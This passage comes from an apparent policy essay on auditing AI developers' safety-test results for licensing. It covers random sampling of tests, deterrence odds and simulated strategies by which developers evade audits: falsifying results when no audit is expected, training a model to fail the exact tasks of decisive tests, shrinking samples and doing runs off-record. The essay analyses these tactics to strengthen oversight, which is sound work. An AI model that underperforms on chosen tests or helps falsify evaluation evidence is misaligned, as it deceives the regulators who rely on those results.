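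If all ten results match, the licensing body knows a good deal about the four decisive tests and much less about the other 36. Six matches from a random sample of those 36 are still compatible, at the 95% level, with as many as 13 wrong results among them. In an example from PCAOB, a sample of 60 with no errors can support the conclusion that the true error rate is no more than 5%, but an application with 40 tests cannot provide a sample that large.

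The random draw is therefore more useful as a deterrent than as a measurement. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) makes a similar case for full official checks of a small random share of audited hiring systems. In this example, if a developer falsifies one minor automated result, there is a 16% chance that the test is drawn. If it falsifies one in each of five applications, the chance that at least one is drawn rises to 58%. Whether that deters the developer depends on the penalty.

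### A developer that tries to beat the plan

A developer can guess which four tests the officials will target, because it knows which results are close to a threshold. It will probably take the most care over those, which is fine, but it may neglect or falsify the others.

Burnat and Davidson simulated a similar strategy over 12 reporting rounds. A company told the truth whenever it expected an audit and added five percentage points to its result in every other round. When the company knew the schedule, auditors never caught it, even if they had chosen the dates at random. When the auditors kept the dates secret, the company could still use two simpler strategies, and the auditors caught both in all 30 simulations. That perfect record is too optimistic, because the simulated auditors always knew the true value and real officials do not. The result still supports drawing the six tests only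 after the developer has filed.

Secrecy does not help if the developer has trained the model to refuse or fail the exact tasks in a decisive test, because the officials would run the same tasks and get the same reassuring score. For at least one of the four targeted tests, they should add new tasks of the same kind and compare the model's scores on the old and new tasks. This would be a small independent rebuild, and neither budget covers its cost.

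A developer could also supply weak evidence on purpose. In another of Burnat and Davidson's simulations, a company cut the sample behind its report from 1,000 cases to 100. The tolerance grew from 3.1 to 9.8 points, so a false gain of five points passed every audit. A minimum sample size exposed the company at the first check. A licensing body can require at least four runs of each automated test for the same reason. But a fixed minimum would be unfair to some human trials, which are small because participants are hard to recruit.

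Bad runs are hardest to find when the developer made them on computers outside its normal records, because tracing jobs to the register would not reveal them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits and consider neither of the top two feasible yet. Auditors could rule out major deception by the company only at the highest level. An official who worked inside the company during testing, or visited without notice, would have a better chance of seeing the runs happen.
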